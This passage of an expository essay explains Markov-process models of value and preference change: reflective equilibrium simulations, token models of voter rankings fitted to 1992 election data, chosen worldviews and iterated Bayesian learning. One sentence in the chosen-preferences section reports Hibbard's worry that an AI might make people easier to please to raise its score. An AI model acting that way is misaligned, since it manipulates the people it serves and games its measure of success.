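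The *achievement function*, Z, scores each combination of commitments and theory. It is a weighted sum of three measures, each between 0 and 1. The formulas below are for a topic with seven sentences.

*Account* measures how well the theory and the commitments match. We add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles but the agent has no view on. If the total is a, account is 1 − (a/7)².

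*Systematicity* is higher for theories that settle many sentences with few principles. If a theory has p principles and settles c sentences, including the principles themselves, its systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)². A theory with a single principle scores 1, however few sentences it settles.

*Faithfulness* measures how far the agent has kept its initial commitments. If it has dropped or reversed f of them, faithfulness is 1 − (f/7)². Adding new commitments does not lower faithfulness.

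In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The agent first holds its commitments fixed and adopts the theory with the highest Z. It then holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments with the highest Z, and it repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. If its current theory or commitments are already among the best, it keeps them. Otherwise it switches to the best option, choosing at random if several tie. This random choice is the only source of chance in the model.

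### A run with two possible endpoints

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with four starting points, A to D, that use the same seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the denial of 4. It may help to think of sentences 1 and 2 as general principles and 3 to 7 as judgments about cases, though the model makes no such distinction.

In case C, the agent starts by accepting sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. These are consistent, but no single principle implies them all. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and sentences 1 and 2 contradict each other. The arrangement is symmetrical, so nothing favors either one.

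In the first step, two theories tie for the highest score, one consisting of sentences 2 and 3 and the other of sentences 1 and 7. If the agent draws the first theory, the run goes as follows, with scores calculated from the formulas above.

| Step | Theory | Accepts | Rejects | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose theory | 2 and 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | – | 0.9705 |
| 2. Revise commitments | 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.9867 |
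| 3. Revise theory | 2 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.9908 |
| 4. Revise commitments | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 0.9918 |

The theory chosen in step 1 contradicts the agent's commitment to sentence 4 and settles sentences 1 and 2, on which the agent has no view. The total a is therefore 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. Account is 0.948, systematicity is 0.980 and faithfulness is still 1. Sentence 2 alone would be simpler, but it would leave sentence 3 unexplained, raising a to 2.6 and lowering Z to 0.952.

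In step 2, the agent adopts exactly the views its theory implies, so it reverses its view on 4. The theory now fits so well that dropping 3 from it reduces account only slightly. Because account falls with the square of a, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers Z by only 0.007, while the simpler theory adds 0.011. The agent therefore drops 3 as a principle in step 3. In step 4 it also drops 3 as a commitment, which raises Z by 0.007 through account and lowers it by 0.006 through faithfulness. Further steps change nothing.

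If the agent had drawn the other theory, the same steps would have led it to a theory consisting of sentence 1 alone. It would accept sentences 1, 3, 4 and 5, reject 2 and 6, and have no view on 7. The two endpoints have the same score and disagree on 1, 2, 4 and 6. If the draw is fair, each endpoint has probability 1/2.

Both are what Beisbart and colleagues call full equilibrium states, meaning that no other combination scores higher from the same start and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. In case D the agent starts with the same views except that it rejects 6 instead of accepting it. This breaks the symmetry, so the agent always ends with sentence 1 instead of having an even chance of doing so.

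### Why every run stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run ends. The agent keeps its present theory or commitments whenever they are among the best options, so every change raises Z and a run can never return to a combination of theory and commitments it has left. With seven sentences, each of which the agent may accept, reject or leave open, there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible sets of commitments and only finitely many theories, so the changes must eventually stop.

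This proof depends on the rule for ties. If the agent drew at random from all the best options, including its current one, it could move back and forth between equally good theories. Under the actual rule, chance affects the path only while the agent is still improving.

A run can end before reaching the best available state because the agent never revises its theory and commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starts on the same seven sentences. Of the fixed points, 95% had the highest possible score, and 75% of these were full equilibria. When they instead varied the weights at random in the four cases, the figures were 88% and 65%.

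### An absorbing process with a record of its start

Beisbart and colleagues don't describe their model as a Markov process, but it is one if the value state includes the current commitments, the current theory, which of the two the agent revises next, and the initial commitments. Given the arguments and the weights, the next step depends only on these four things. The initial commitments matter because faithfulness compares every later set of views with them. The fixed points are absorbing states, and the proof above shows that every run ends in one of them.

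The long-run result is therefore a distribution over endpoints. Starting from case C, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the two endpoints, and starting from cases A, B and D, it gives probability 1 to the endpoint with sentence 1. No step changes the record of the initial commitments, so a run that begins with one starting set can't enter a value state that belongs to another. With seven sentences, the process splits into 2,187 separate parts, one for each possible starting set, and each part has at least one absorbing state, so the process cannot be ergodic.

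The agents in cases A, B and D start with different views but end with the same theory and commitments, and only the record of where they began distinguishes them. Someone who cared only about the final views could say that these three starts no longer matter.

Removing faithfulness from the score would make the record unnecessary, but it would not make the process ergodic. Any theory with a single principle has perfect systematicity, and account is also perfect if the agent's commitments are exactly what that principle implies. Without faithfulness, every such combination has a Z of 1, and an agent that reaches one stays there. The seven sentences and their negations give fourteen of these states. Which one an agent reaches would still depend on its first commitments, because the first theory has to fit them.

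### The no-convergence objection

Critics of reflective equilibrium had argued for decades that it can't justify anything if people who apply it properly end up with different views. Freivogel takes his version of this objection from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is reflective equilibrium enough?* (2010), which argues that the method is too weak as an account of justification. Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument that one person with one starting point must reach a single result, but deny that people with different starting points must reach the same one. Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson object that a single starting point can lead to several results, because the outcome may depend on the order of revisions or because several revisions may be equally permissible.

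Tied options represent equally permissible revisions, and the model chooses among them at random. The agent compares all possible theories, or all possible sets of commitments, in a single step, so the model has none of the order effects that Bonevac and McPherson describe. Freivogel notes that ties are therefore the only source of path dependence during a run.

To measure how often results differ, he generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each on seven sentences, and drew two random sets of initial commitments for each, giving 26,000 setups. He weighted account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10, a combination that did well at producing full equilibria in a separate search. When options tied, the program followed all of them instead of picking one. He counted only full equilibria because he thought the method should be judged by its best results.

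Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these reached exactly one. In the other 3,181, or 23%, the same person with the same initial commitments could reach different full equilibria depending on how ties were resolved. Freivogel counts the possible endpoints from each start but doesn't report their probabilities, so we can't tell whether the alternatives were about equally likely or one was rare. The 77% with exactly one may also include setups in which some ties led to fixed points that weren't full equilibria, since he left those out.

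Different starts mattered more. In 2,444 pairs, each starting set led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two sets reached the same one in 648 pairs (27%). Ties can't explain the disagreement in the other 1,796 pairs, because neither start had a second full equilibrium to reach, so it must come from the initial commitments.

Freivogel also tested a weaker kind of agreement. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both starts reached a full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the beginning and 31% at the end. Of the pairs that began compatible, 83% remained so, and 27% of the incompatible ones became compatible. Part of this increase comes from each agent removing its own contradictions. A random starting set may contradict itself, which makes it incompatible with every other set, whereas a full equilibrium is always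 consistent. Average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical views, rose less, from 0.46 to 0.57.

In a second experiment, he took 30 sets of arguments and ran the process from all 2,186 non-empty sets of initial commitments. For the median set of arguments, 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. In the case he shows in detail, 1,143 starts led to 22 endpoints. The median endpoint was reached from 23 starts, but the average must be at least 52, so a few endpoints have much larger basins. The long-run weights over a population would depend on how many people began in each basin, as well as on how ties were broken.

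### Which weights bring people together

Freivogel repeated both experiments with other weights. The first column below gives the weights of account, systematicity and faithfulness in that order.

| Weights | Starts with exactly one full equilibrium | Pairs reaching the same one | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
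| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

The number of endpoints falls steadily as systematicity gets more weight. Freivogel suggests that a strong preference for simple, broad theories leaves fewer theories to choose from, and he thinks critics of the method overlook this. The agents in the last row give the most weight to faithfulness to their initial commitments and agree least often, but they also give the least weight to systematicity, so that row can't separate the two effects. The third and fourth rows are a better comparison because systematicity has the same weight in both. Shifting weight from account to faithfulness, which rises from 0.10 to 0.25, lowers agreement from 31% to 24% and hardly changes the number of endpoints.

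For all the weights tested, between 77% and 83% of starts have exactly one full equilibrium. In these simulations, the weights have a much larger effect on how much the start matters than on how often chance can change the result.

These weights aren't facts about people. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each agent may choose its own. If agents may choose their weights, the endpoint distribution depends on a choice that reflection doesn't determine.

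### The pluralist reply

Freivogel accepts that the method doesn't produce unique results, even in a model much simpler than real moral thinking. He expects multiple results to be more common in real cases. A detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements, which would allow over 3^100 sets of commitments and far more opportunities for ties. He concludes that demanding a single result is too strict and that several incompatible views can each be justified.

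He denies that this makes everything justifiable, since hundreds of starting sets lead to a couple of dozen endpoints. But for each of the 30 sets of arguments, every sentence was accepted in some endpoint and rejected in another, so any single claim was part of a justified view for somebody. One person's range was much narrower. Only 8 of 30,879 individual starts had endpoints that between them accepted and rejected every sentence.

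The reply is a reasonable defense of the method, because a way of justifying views needn't lead everyone to the same ones. It is less helpful to someone who wants to act on the result of another person's reflection. In case C, pluralism implies that both endpoints are justified for the agent, but it doesn't settle which to act on or whether their probabilities matter. Beisbart and colleagues raise the related question of whether following every branch of a tied process would be better than letting chance decide. Following every branch preserves all the endpoints the agent could have reached, not just the one from a single random run.

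Agents in these simulations also reflect alone. In *Reflective equilibrium*, their introduction to a collection of papers on the method, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a model by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter in which agents talk to each other. Each agent classifies examples by their distance from a central point, moves the point as it learns, and tells its neighbors how it has classified each example. The neighbors use these precedents mainly to break ties between their rule and their first intuition. Members of groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on the same principle. Neighbors' precedents break some of the ties that random draws break in the model of Beisbart and colleagues, so ties within a group tend to be broken the same way. This helps the members of one group agree, but it doesn't show that two separate groups would settle on the same principle.

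In another paper in the collection, Folke Tersman argues that people shouldn't use a judgment in the method if others who are equally well placed to judge reject it. That would give people more similar starting points, but he admits that having fewer judgments makes it more likely that several revisions are equally good. In the model, his proposal would make the result depend less on the starting point and more on chance.

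### Agents who revise one view at a time

No real person could compare every possible theory at each step. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, points out that 20 sentences allow about 3.5 billion sets of commitments. His agents can add, drop or reverse only one sentence at a time, which leaves about 40 options per step, and they still break ties at random. He uses them to study when citizens with different moral doctrines would come to accept the same conception of justice. He says the outcome could depend on the agents' random choices, their initial commitments and the arguments current in their society, among other things. According to Brun and colleagues, agreement was more likely in his simulations when more of the doctrines implied the shared conception.

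Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants. One revises one sentence at a time, one replaces the squared penalties with linear ones, and one does both. The simulations covered 576,000 setups and produced more than 4.1 million branches, an average of about seven per setup, although different branches can end in the same place. Freivogel and Cacean stopped 2,765 setups early because the setups had too many branches or ran for too many steps. They drew no general conclusion about which version is best, because the behavior of all four depends so much on the weights, the number of sentences and other details. The percentages in Freivogel's study therefore describe small random problems under particular rules, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for human moral reflection.

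### What would happen if settled agents were disturbed

Freivogel mentions that equilibria are only provisional, since an agent that learns of others' disagreement may have to start revising again. The simulated agents never face this, because a run ends when the agent settles. But the model's rules determine what would happen if something changed an agent's views afterwards and the agent resumed the usual steps.

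In case C, the tie leads the agent to sentence 1, after which it accepts 1, 3, 4 and 5, rejects 2 and 6, and has no view on 7. If its view on any one or two sentences changes, the agent returns to where it was, because the best theory for the altered views is still sentence 1, with or without a view on 7. If its views on 1, 2 and 6 are all reversed, its best theory becomes 2 and 3, and the remaining steps take it to the other endpoint. If each view had an independent 1% chance of reversal, the chance of reversing these three at once would be one in a million, and some other combinations of three or more reversals would add to the agent's chance of leaving its endpoint.

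The agents from cases C and D have settled on the same theory and commitments, but the agent from case C began by accepting sentence 6 and the agent from case D began by rejecting it. If the same three views are then reversed in each, both agents move to sentence 2 but end with different commitments because they began differently. In the last step, the agent from case C gives up sentence 3, as in the table, while the agent from case D keeps it. By then the agent from case D has already reversed two of its initial commitments, on 4 and 6, and giving up a third would lose it 0.010 on faithfulness and gain it only 0.007 on account.

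If disturbances kept coming and any change of view were possible, no endpoint would be absorbing. An agent from case C would move back and forth between the two endpoints, spending equal time near each if the disturbances were symmetric between them. How the first tie was broken would eventually stop mattering. The initial commitments would still matter, because the agent's views would be compared with them for faithfulness after every disturbance. Each set of initial commitments would therefore have its own stationary distribution.

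To get one stationary distribution for everyone, the disturbances would also have to change the record of the initial commitments. For example, each disturbance could reset the record, so that the agent counted as faithful if it kept the views it held just after the latest disturbance. Beisbart and colleagues include faithfulness because the initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and because an agent that moves too far from them may no longer be thinking about the same topic. Resetting the record would give up both protections.

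## Voters' preferences as a random walk

Nothing disturbs the simulated agents once they have settled, but real people keep hearing things that might change their minds. In the 1990s Jean-Claude Falmagne, Jean-Paul Doignon, Michel Regenwetter, Bernard Grofman and others built a theory of preference that accounts for this. A person's state is a ranking of some options, such as the candidates in an election, and small pieces of information keep moving options up or down the ranking. The process has a stationary distribution with an exact formula, and the group tested the model on survey answers from real voters.

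Falmagne and Doignon (1997), in *Stochastic Evolution of Rationality*, call the pieces of information "tokens". A token might be a neighbor's remark, a poster or a moment in a televised debate. Researchers don't have to observe the tokens, which Falmagne and Doignon compare to the particles of statistical physics, whose combined effect physicists can calculate without following any single one. Tokens arrive by a Poisson process, so they come at random moments and at an average rate that doesn't depend on what came before. The next ranking depends only on the present ranking and the next token, so the rankings form a Markov process, as Falmagne and Doignon say.

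### Two options

Suppose a voter ranks two candidates, A and B, with no ties. Tokens that favor A arrive at an average rate of p per month, and tokens that favor B at an average rate of q per month. Each token moves the candidate it favors to first place, or changes nothing if that candidate is already first.

In a large crowd of such voters, let xA be the fraction with A first and xB the fraction with B first. Balancing the flows between the two groups, as in the three-state example, gives

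p × xB = q × xA, so xA/xB = p/q.

If three tokens favor A for every one that favors B, then 75% of voters will rank A first in the long run, whatever their original preferences. Those preferences also stop mattering quickly, because each voter's ranking follows the latest token. They affect only voters who haven't yet received a token, and the chance of that after t months is e^(−(p + q)t). With p = 3 and q = 1, it is below 2% after one month.

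Allowing ties changes the long-run odds. Suppose each step toward A still happens at rate p and each step toward B at rate q, but a voter must pass through a tie to get from one side to the other. Falmagne and Doignon's formula then gives weights of p² for A first, p × q for a tie and q² for B first. With p = 3 and q = 1, these are 9, 3 and 1, so A's advantage over B grows from 3:1 to 9:1, although the balance of information hasn't changed. A voter who has B first now needs two steps to reach A, and a token for B in between cancels the first step. The effect of the starting preference also fades more slowly, and its most persistent part is still about 10% of its original size after one month.

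The long-run odds therefore depend partly on how many steps a change of mind takes. Researchers who assumed different numbers of steps would get different odds, even if they had all counted the messages correctly.

### Thirteen rankings

Three candidates can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. Six are complete rankings, three have one candidate ahead of two tied ones, three have two tied candidates ahead of the third, and one has all three tied. The group's model for this case has four tokens for each candidate, one for each of the messages "best", "not the best", "worst" and "not the worst".

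Falmagne, Hsu and colleagues (2008), in *Stochastic applications of media theory*, describe a voter in the 1992 US presidential election who prefers Ross Perot to George H. W. Bush and Bush to Bill Clinton. A token that Perot is not the best brings Bush level with him. If the voter next hears that Clinton is the best, nothing changes, because Clinton is in last place. The voter must first hear that Clinton is not the worst, which leaves all three tied. Hearing that Clinton is the best then moves him to the top. Reversing a complete ranking takes at least four tokens that each change the voter's preferences.

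Falmagne and Doignon expect people to become more rigid as their preferences become more detailed. In the model with 13 rankings, six of the twelve tokens can move a voter who ranks all three candidates equally, but only two can move a voter with a complete ranking. Early tokens can therefore have a large effect for a while. An indifferent voter who hears that Clinton is best and then that Bush is best ranks Clinton first, but would rank Bush first after hearing the same tokens in the opposite order.

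Two numbers per candidate determine the long-run probabilities of the rankings. The first, a, is the frequency of "is the best" tokens divided by the frequency of "is not the best" tokens. The second, b, is the same ratio for "is the worst" and "is not the worst". Regenwetter calls them the positive and negative bias ratios in *Mathematical Representations of Preference and Utility*. Each ranking's long-run probability is its weight, given below, divided by the sum of all 13 weights.

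| Ranking | How many | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All three tied | 1 | 1 |
| One candidate first, the others tied | 3 | a of the first |
| One candidate last, the others tied | 3 | b of the last |
| Complete ranking | 6 | a of the first × b of the last |

The published formula is more general. For each ranking, Falmagne and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens on direct routes to it from other rankings. For the ranking Clinton, Bush, Perot, these are the tokens that Clinton is the best, that Bush and Perot are not, that Perot is the worst, and that Clinton and Bush are not. Dividing each product by the product for complete indifference gives the weights in the table.

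They prove the formula by balancing flows between rankings. "Clinton is the best" moves an indifferent voter to a ranking with Clinton first and the others tied, and "Clinton is not the best" moves the voter back. The new ranking has *a* times the weight of indifference, but each voter there returns at 1/*a* times the rate at which an indifferent voter leaves, so the two flows cancel. The flows between every other pair of neighboring rankings cancel in the same way. Voters can get from any ranking to any other, and some tokens change nothing, so the process is irreducible and aperiodic, and its long-run distribution doesn't depend on where voters start.

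With invented ratios of a = 2 and b = 0.5 for Clinton, 1 and 1 for Bush, and 0.5 and 2 for Perot, the 13 weights add up to 17.25. In the long run, 46% of voters have Clinton alone in first place, 20% have Bush and 7% have Perot. The remaining 26% have a tie for first place.

Falmagne and colleagues prove the formula for any *medium*, a set of states and tokens in which any state can reach any other by a direct route and a reverse token can undo each step. One example is the 19 partial orders on three candidates, in which a voter may prefer Bush to Clinton but have no view on how either compares with Perot. The formula also doesn't require a steady flow of news. Falmagne and Doignon note that the long-run probabilities would stay the same if tokens arrived faster as the election approached.

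### From rankings to random utilities

Economists often describe varying choices with a *random utility model*, in which each option's utility varies at random and the chance of a ranking is the chance that the utilities fall in that order. Falmagne had shown earlier that, for rankings without ties, the token process leads to a random utility model of the type that Block and Marschak studied in 1960. One can construct the utilities by drawing a ranking according to its long-run probability, then giving its first option a utility of 3, its second 2 and its third 1. Each order of the utilities then has the same probability as the matching ranking has in the long run.

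This gives economists an account of where random utilities might come from, but it also means that very different histories can produce the same survey result. Suppose 75% of people prefer A. Everyone might have a lifelong preference, or everyone might be changing sides repeatedly, with three tokens for A arriving for each one for B. The starting preference lasts forever in the first population but soon becomes irrelevant in the second. If the same people were surveyed again after a long interval, everyone in the first population would give the same answer, but only 62.5% of the second would.

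### The 1992 panel

The 1992 National Election Study interviewed the same people before and after the election, a few months apart. Falmagne and colleagues report that 2,032 respondents rated Bush, Clinton and Perot on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. They kept only the order of the three ratings, so a respondent who gave Bush and Clinton 70 and Perot 40 had Bush and Clinton tied ahead of Perot. They estimated the token probabilities separately for Democrats, Independents and Republicans, and assumed that the process had already reached its long-run distribution by the first interview.

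Regenwetter, Falmagne and Grofman (1999), in *A stochastic model of preference change*, concluded from the estimates that negative campaigning had played a major role. In their account, Democrats and Republicans had faced a lot of contradictory information about Perot, and the three groups had received or perceived different information. After the election, Republicans became less favorable to Bush and Perot.

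Regenwetter's tutorial reports how well the model fits data from 2,024 respondents. His measure, G², grows with the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. If the model is correct, G² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observed frequencies minus the number of fitted parameters.

| Hypothesis | G² | Degrees of freedom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
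| Long-run formula, before the election | 21.6 | 18 | Good fit |
| Long-run formula, after the election | 36.5 | 18 | Very poor fit |
| Full model, both interviews | 268.2 | 262 | Excellent fit |
| Same information for all three groups | 950 | 12 | Rejected |
| Same information before and after the election | 47.9 | 18 | Rejected |

The full model fits well partly because it lets the token probabilities change between the interviews. The long-run formula fits the first interview well, but this is a weak test because the formula uses 18 fitted ratios to explain 36 independent frequencies.

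Regenwetter attributes the poor fit after the election to a new process that had started between the interviews. Voters were hearing different things, and their rankings hadn't yet settled into the new process's stationary distribution. A stationary distribution describes people well only if their surroundings stay the same for longer than they take to adjust, and the 1992 election broke that condition.

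The differences between the groups also limit the model. When Falmagne and colleagues pooled Democrats, Independents and Republicans, all their models fitted extremely poorly. Each group needs its own long-run distribution, and the model has no tokens that move a voter from one group to another. In the model, a voter's starting group therefore has a permanent effect, even though the effect of their starting ranking fades.

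Hsu, Regenwetter and Falmagne (2005) showed in *The tune in-and-out model* that both this model and a rival by Böckenholt also underestimated how many people would give the same ranking twice. They proposed that some voters stop paying attention for a time. A "tune-out" token freezes a voter's ranking until a "tune-in" token releases it, so each of the 13 rankings has an active and a frozen state, making 26 states in all. This greatly improved the fit. Falmagne and colleagues report a preliminary finding that Independents were the most likely to tune out and Republicans the least.

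In the versions that Falmagne and colleagues tested, the chances of tuning in and out are the same for every ranking within a group. Tuning out therefore slows changes in voters' rankings without altering any ranking's long-run share. But if voters with one ranking tuned out more often than others, that ranking's long-run share would rise without anyone hearing a new argument for it.

Two interviews a few months apart also can't distinguish frozen voters who tune out for a year from those who will never change their minds. The model is ergodic because it gives every token, including those that release frozen voters, some chance of arriving. If some voters never tuned in again, their starting preferences would last indefinitely.

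Recoding the thermometer scores adds uncertainty. According to *Towards Meaningful Inferences From Attitudinal Thermometer Ratings*, someone who gives two candidates different scores may not prefer one to the other. Falmagne and Doignon suggested counting a preference only when the scores differ by more than a threshold. In Regenwetter's analysis, the majority order in 1992 was Clinton, Bush, Perot at every threshold, but in the 1980 survey Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan switched places in the majority order once the threshold reached 30 points.

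### Exposure and judgment

With two options, the long-run odds equal the ratio of the tokens people receive for each. If A's campaign doubled its tokens, A's odds would double, even if the campaign said nothing new. In the paper that introduced the model with 13 rankings, Falmagne, Regenwetter and Grofman describe the token parameters as "descriptive of the environment". Regenwetter presents this as an advantage because it lets researchers study a campaign without analyzing the mass media. But it is a serious objection to using the model to serve people's reflected values, because the stationary distribution would give the most weight to whatever people hear most often. Similarly, in some models of learners who teach one another, the stationary distribution gives the most weight to what the learners were already inclined to believe.

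People exercise some judgment about what they hear, but the estimates can't separate that judgment from the rate at which tokens arrive. If six tokens for A arrive each month and a voter dismisses half, the rankings change exactly as they would if three arrived and the voter accepted them all. Falmagne and colleagues show that a version of the formula still holds if each token's probability is the product of two terms, one for an outside source and one for its effect on a person with a particular ranking. This model could have up to 155 independent parameters for the 13 rankings, and they say it would require extensive sequential data.

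Falmagne and Doignon raised similar problems themselves, noting that voters read different newspapers and have different neighbors, and that some filter tokens through their preconceptions. In the two-option case, suppose everyone ignores half of the tokens that go against their current view. The long-run odds stay at p to q, but the influence of voters' starting views fades at half the speed. If only A's supporters ignore tokens like this, A's long-run odds double.

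Some work in political science suggests that voters' preferences depend on more than exposure to messages. In *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011) compared two accounts of campaigns. In the first, support for a candidate is equally likely to rise or fall at any time. In the second, the economy and partisanship determine the result, and the campaign gives voters a chance to reach positions that were already settled for them. They found substantial effects of the second sort in the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008. The token model is a random walk that, unlike the first account, also pulls voters back toward a long-run distribution. It differs from the second account in that messages, rather than the voters' own circumstances, set that distribution.

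Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable When Votes Are so Predictable?*, concluded that the news media matter in presidential elections because they convey the candidates' positions on important issues, not because of misleading advertisements or spin. If that is right, exposure partly helps people find out which candidate fits the values they already have. This is close to what extrapolation should do, but the token model doesn't distinguish a token that informs a voter from one that merely repeats a slogan.

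A ranking may also contain too little information to serve as a value state. Lodge and colleagues (1995) found that people forget most of the campaign information they meet but remember their overall evaluation of each candidate, which they use when they vote. This supports treating the present attitude as a sufficient record of the past. But an overall evaluation can be strong or weak, and a ranking doesn't record that strength. Regenwetter notes that the model has no reinforcement, so a voter who has heard a hundred times that Clinton is the best is as easy to sway as one who has heard it once. This could be another reason the model predicted too few unchanged rankings.

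### Choosing an outlook deliberately

Unlike the token model, the theory of chosen preferences (Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman, 2021) treats changes of preference as decisions. A person chooses the worldview through which they will evaluate their experiences, taking into account how the change will affect what they do. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people who find it hard to see things from a different worldview end up with a pure worldview, not a mixture. *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Liu, 2026) shows that this isn't always true.

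In Liu's simplest example there are two worldviews and three actions, which the worldviews rate as follows.

| | Compromise | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Worldview 2 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

A person with a mixed worldview rates each action by the weighted average of the two worldviews' ratings. In each period they choose an action and the mixture they will hold next. Changing the mixture carries no penalty, but they can't commit themselves to later choices. They rate future actions partly by the worldview they will hold then, with weight 1 − λ, and partly by their present one, with weight λ. A high λ means low "mindset flexibility".

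Someone who gives each worldview a weight of one half rates A and B at −1 each, so they take the compromise, which they rate at 0. If they adopted worldview 1 completely, they would choose A and rate it at 1, but their present self rates it at −1. With weight λ on the present self's rating and 1 − λ on the future self's, the value of adopting worldview 1 is (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ. If λ is below 1/2, this is greater than 0, and the person adopts one of the pure worldviews in a single step and keeps it. If λ is above 1/2, they take the compromise forever, and their weight on each worldview stays between 1/4 and 3/4. Both pure worldviews are absorbing at every λ.

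The mixed worldview lasts because the compromise has exactly the same value under both worldviews. Liu proves that if, for every action that some mixture would choose, the action has a higher value under one pure worldview than under any other, then every stationary equilibrium leads to a pure worldview. If the compromise's two values differ only slightly, the person eventually approaches a pure worldview but may first keep choosing the compromise for a very long time, as people stayed put in the three-state example when the chances of leaving were very small.

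Except when there is a tie, the starting worldview and λ determine the outcome in the example. When λ is below 1/2, the person in the middle is indifferent between the two pure worldviews, and the theory doesn't determine which they adopt. If the person tossed a coin, the endpoint distribution would put probability 1/2 on each, whatever messages they had heard.

People in this theory choose an outlook partly by how much they would enjoy life with it, so an outlook chosen deliberately is not necessarily well judged. Suppose we add 1 to all of worldview 1's ratings. Someone who held it would choose the same actions as before, but the person in the middle would now prefer to adopt worldview 1 whenever λ is below 1/2. Liu notes that comparing ratings between worldviews in this way is a substantive assumption of the theory. Hibbard worried that an AI might make people easier to please in order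 to raise its score, and people in this theory have a reason to make themselves easier to please.

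## Chains of learners and the pull of prior belief

In *iterated learning*, each person learns from the behavior of an earlier learner and then teaches the next through their own behavior. Children learn languages this way, from adults who learned the same language as children. The long-run result depends on the people who do the learning, whereas in the token model the messages people hear determine where their rankings settle.

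Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed such chains as Markov processes. They proved that, under certain conditions, the stationary distribution is the learners' *prior*, the probabilities the learners give to the possibilities before seeing evidence. They wrote mainly about language but expected the same result for legends, religious concepts and social norms. They did not discuss a single person's reflection.

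### Why the prior wins

Each learner in the model sees data that the previous learner produced. It combines the data with its prior by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior* probability for each hypothesis, adopts one hypothesis, and produces data from it for the next learner. All learners have the same prior and know how likely each hypothesis is to produce any given data. They choose a hypothesis by *sampling*, so a learner who gives a hypothesis a posterior probability of 30% has a 30% chance of adopting it.

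Suppose a community passes on an attitude toward strangers. Hypothesis A is that strangers deserve trust, and hypothesis B is that they don't. The prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner watches the previous one meet a single stranger. People who hold A help the stranger 90% of the time, and people who hold B refuse 90% of the time. If the shares of A and B match the prior, the four combinations have these probabilities:

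| | Helps | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Holds A | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Holds B | 0.02 | 0.18 |

A learner who sees help gives A a probability of 0.72/0.74, or 97%. One who sees a refusal gives it 0.08/0.26, or 31%. If the previous learner held A, the chance that the next one adopts B is 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692, or about 0.09. If the previous learner held B, the chance that the next one adopts A is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.37.

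This is the same kind of two-state chain as the frog with its two coins. The long-run share of A is 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094) = 0.8, which equals the prior probability of A. Each generation multiplies the influence of the starting attitude by 1 − 0.374 − 0.094, or about 0.53, so about 2% of it remains after six generations.

The shares stay at the prior because the flows between hypotheses cancel there. The flow from A to B by way of a helpful act is 0.72 × 0.02/0.74, the share of people who hold A and help times the chance that someone who sees help adopts B. The flow from B to A is 0.02 × 0.72/0.74, which is equal. The flows by way of a refusal also cancel, and so do the flows between any two hypotheses by way of any data. Griffiths and Kalish point out that statisticians use the same alternating procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from distributions that are hard to compute directly.

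They also explain the result in plain words. The first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior acts again at every generation.

With better data, the influence of the starting point fades more slowly, but the long-run share of each attitude stays the same. If each learner watches three encounters instead of one, the chances of switching fall to about 0.03 and 0.11, and the multiplier rises to 0.87. The starting influence then takes 27 generations to fall to 2%, but the long-run share of A is still 0.8. The influence would never fade only if behavior always revealed a person's attitude, because then nobody would ever switch, and A and B would both be absorbing states.

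A chain can also preserve its starting point if learners get more data with each generation. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that slightly longer training sessions at each generation are enough to do this forever. Slight growth is enough because the chance of switching falls roughly exponentially with the amount of data, so the chances over all future generations can add up to a small total. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to such a chain because its transition probabilities change between generations.

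Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including limits of memory and habits carried over from other subjects, so a prior need not be a considered opinion. They prefer to think of it as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting the hypothesis. The long-run weights then measure how easily people pick up a hypothesis.

### Choosing the best hypothesis, and hearing from the world

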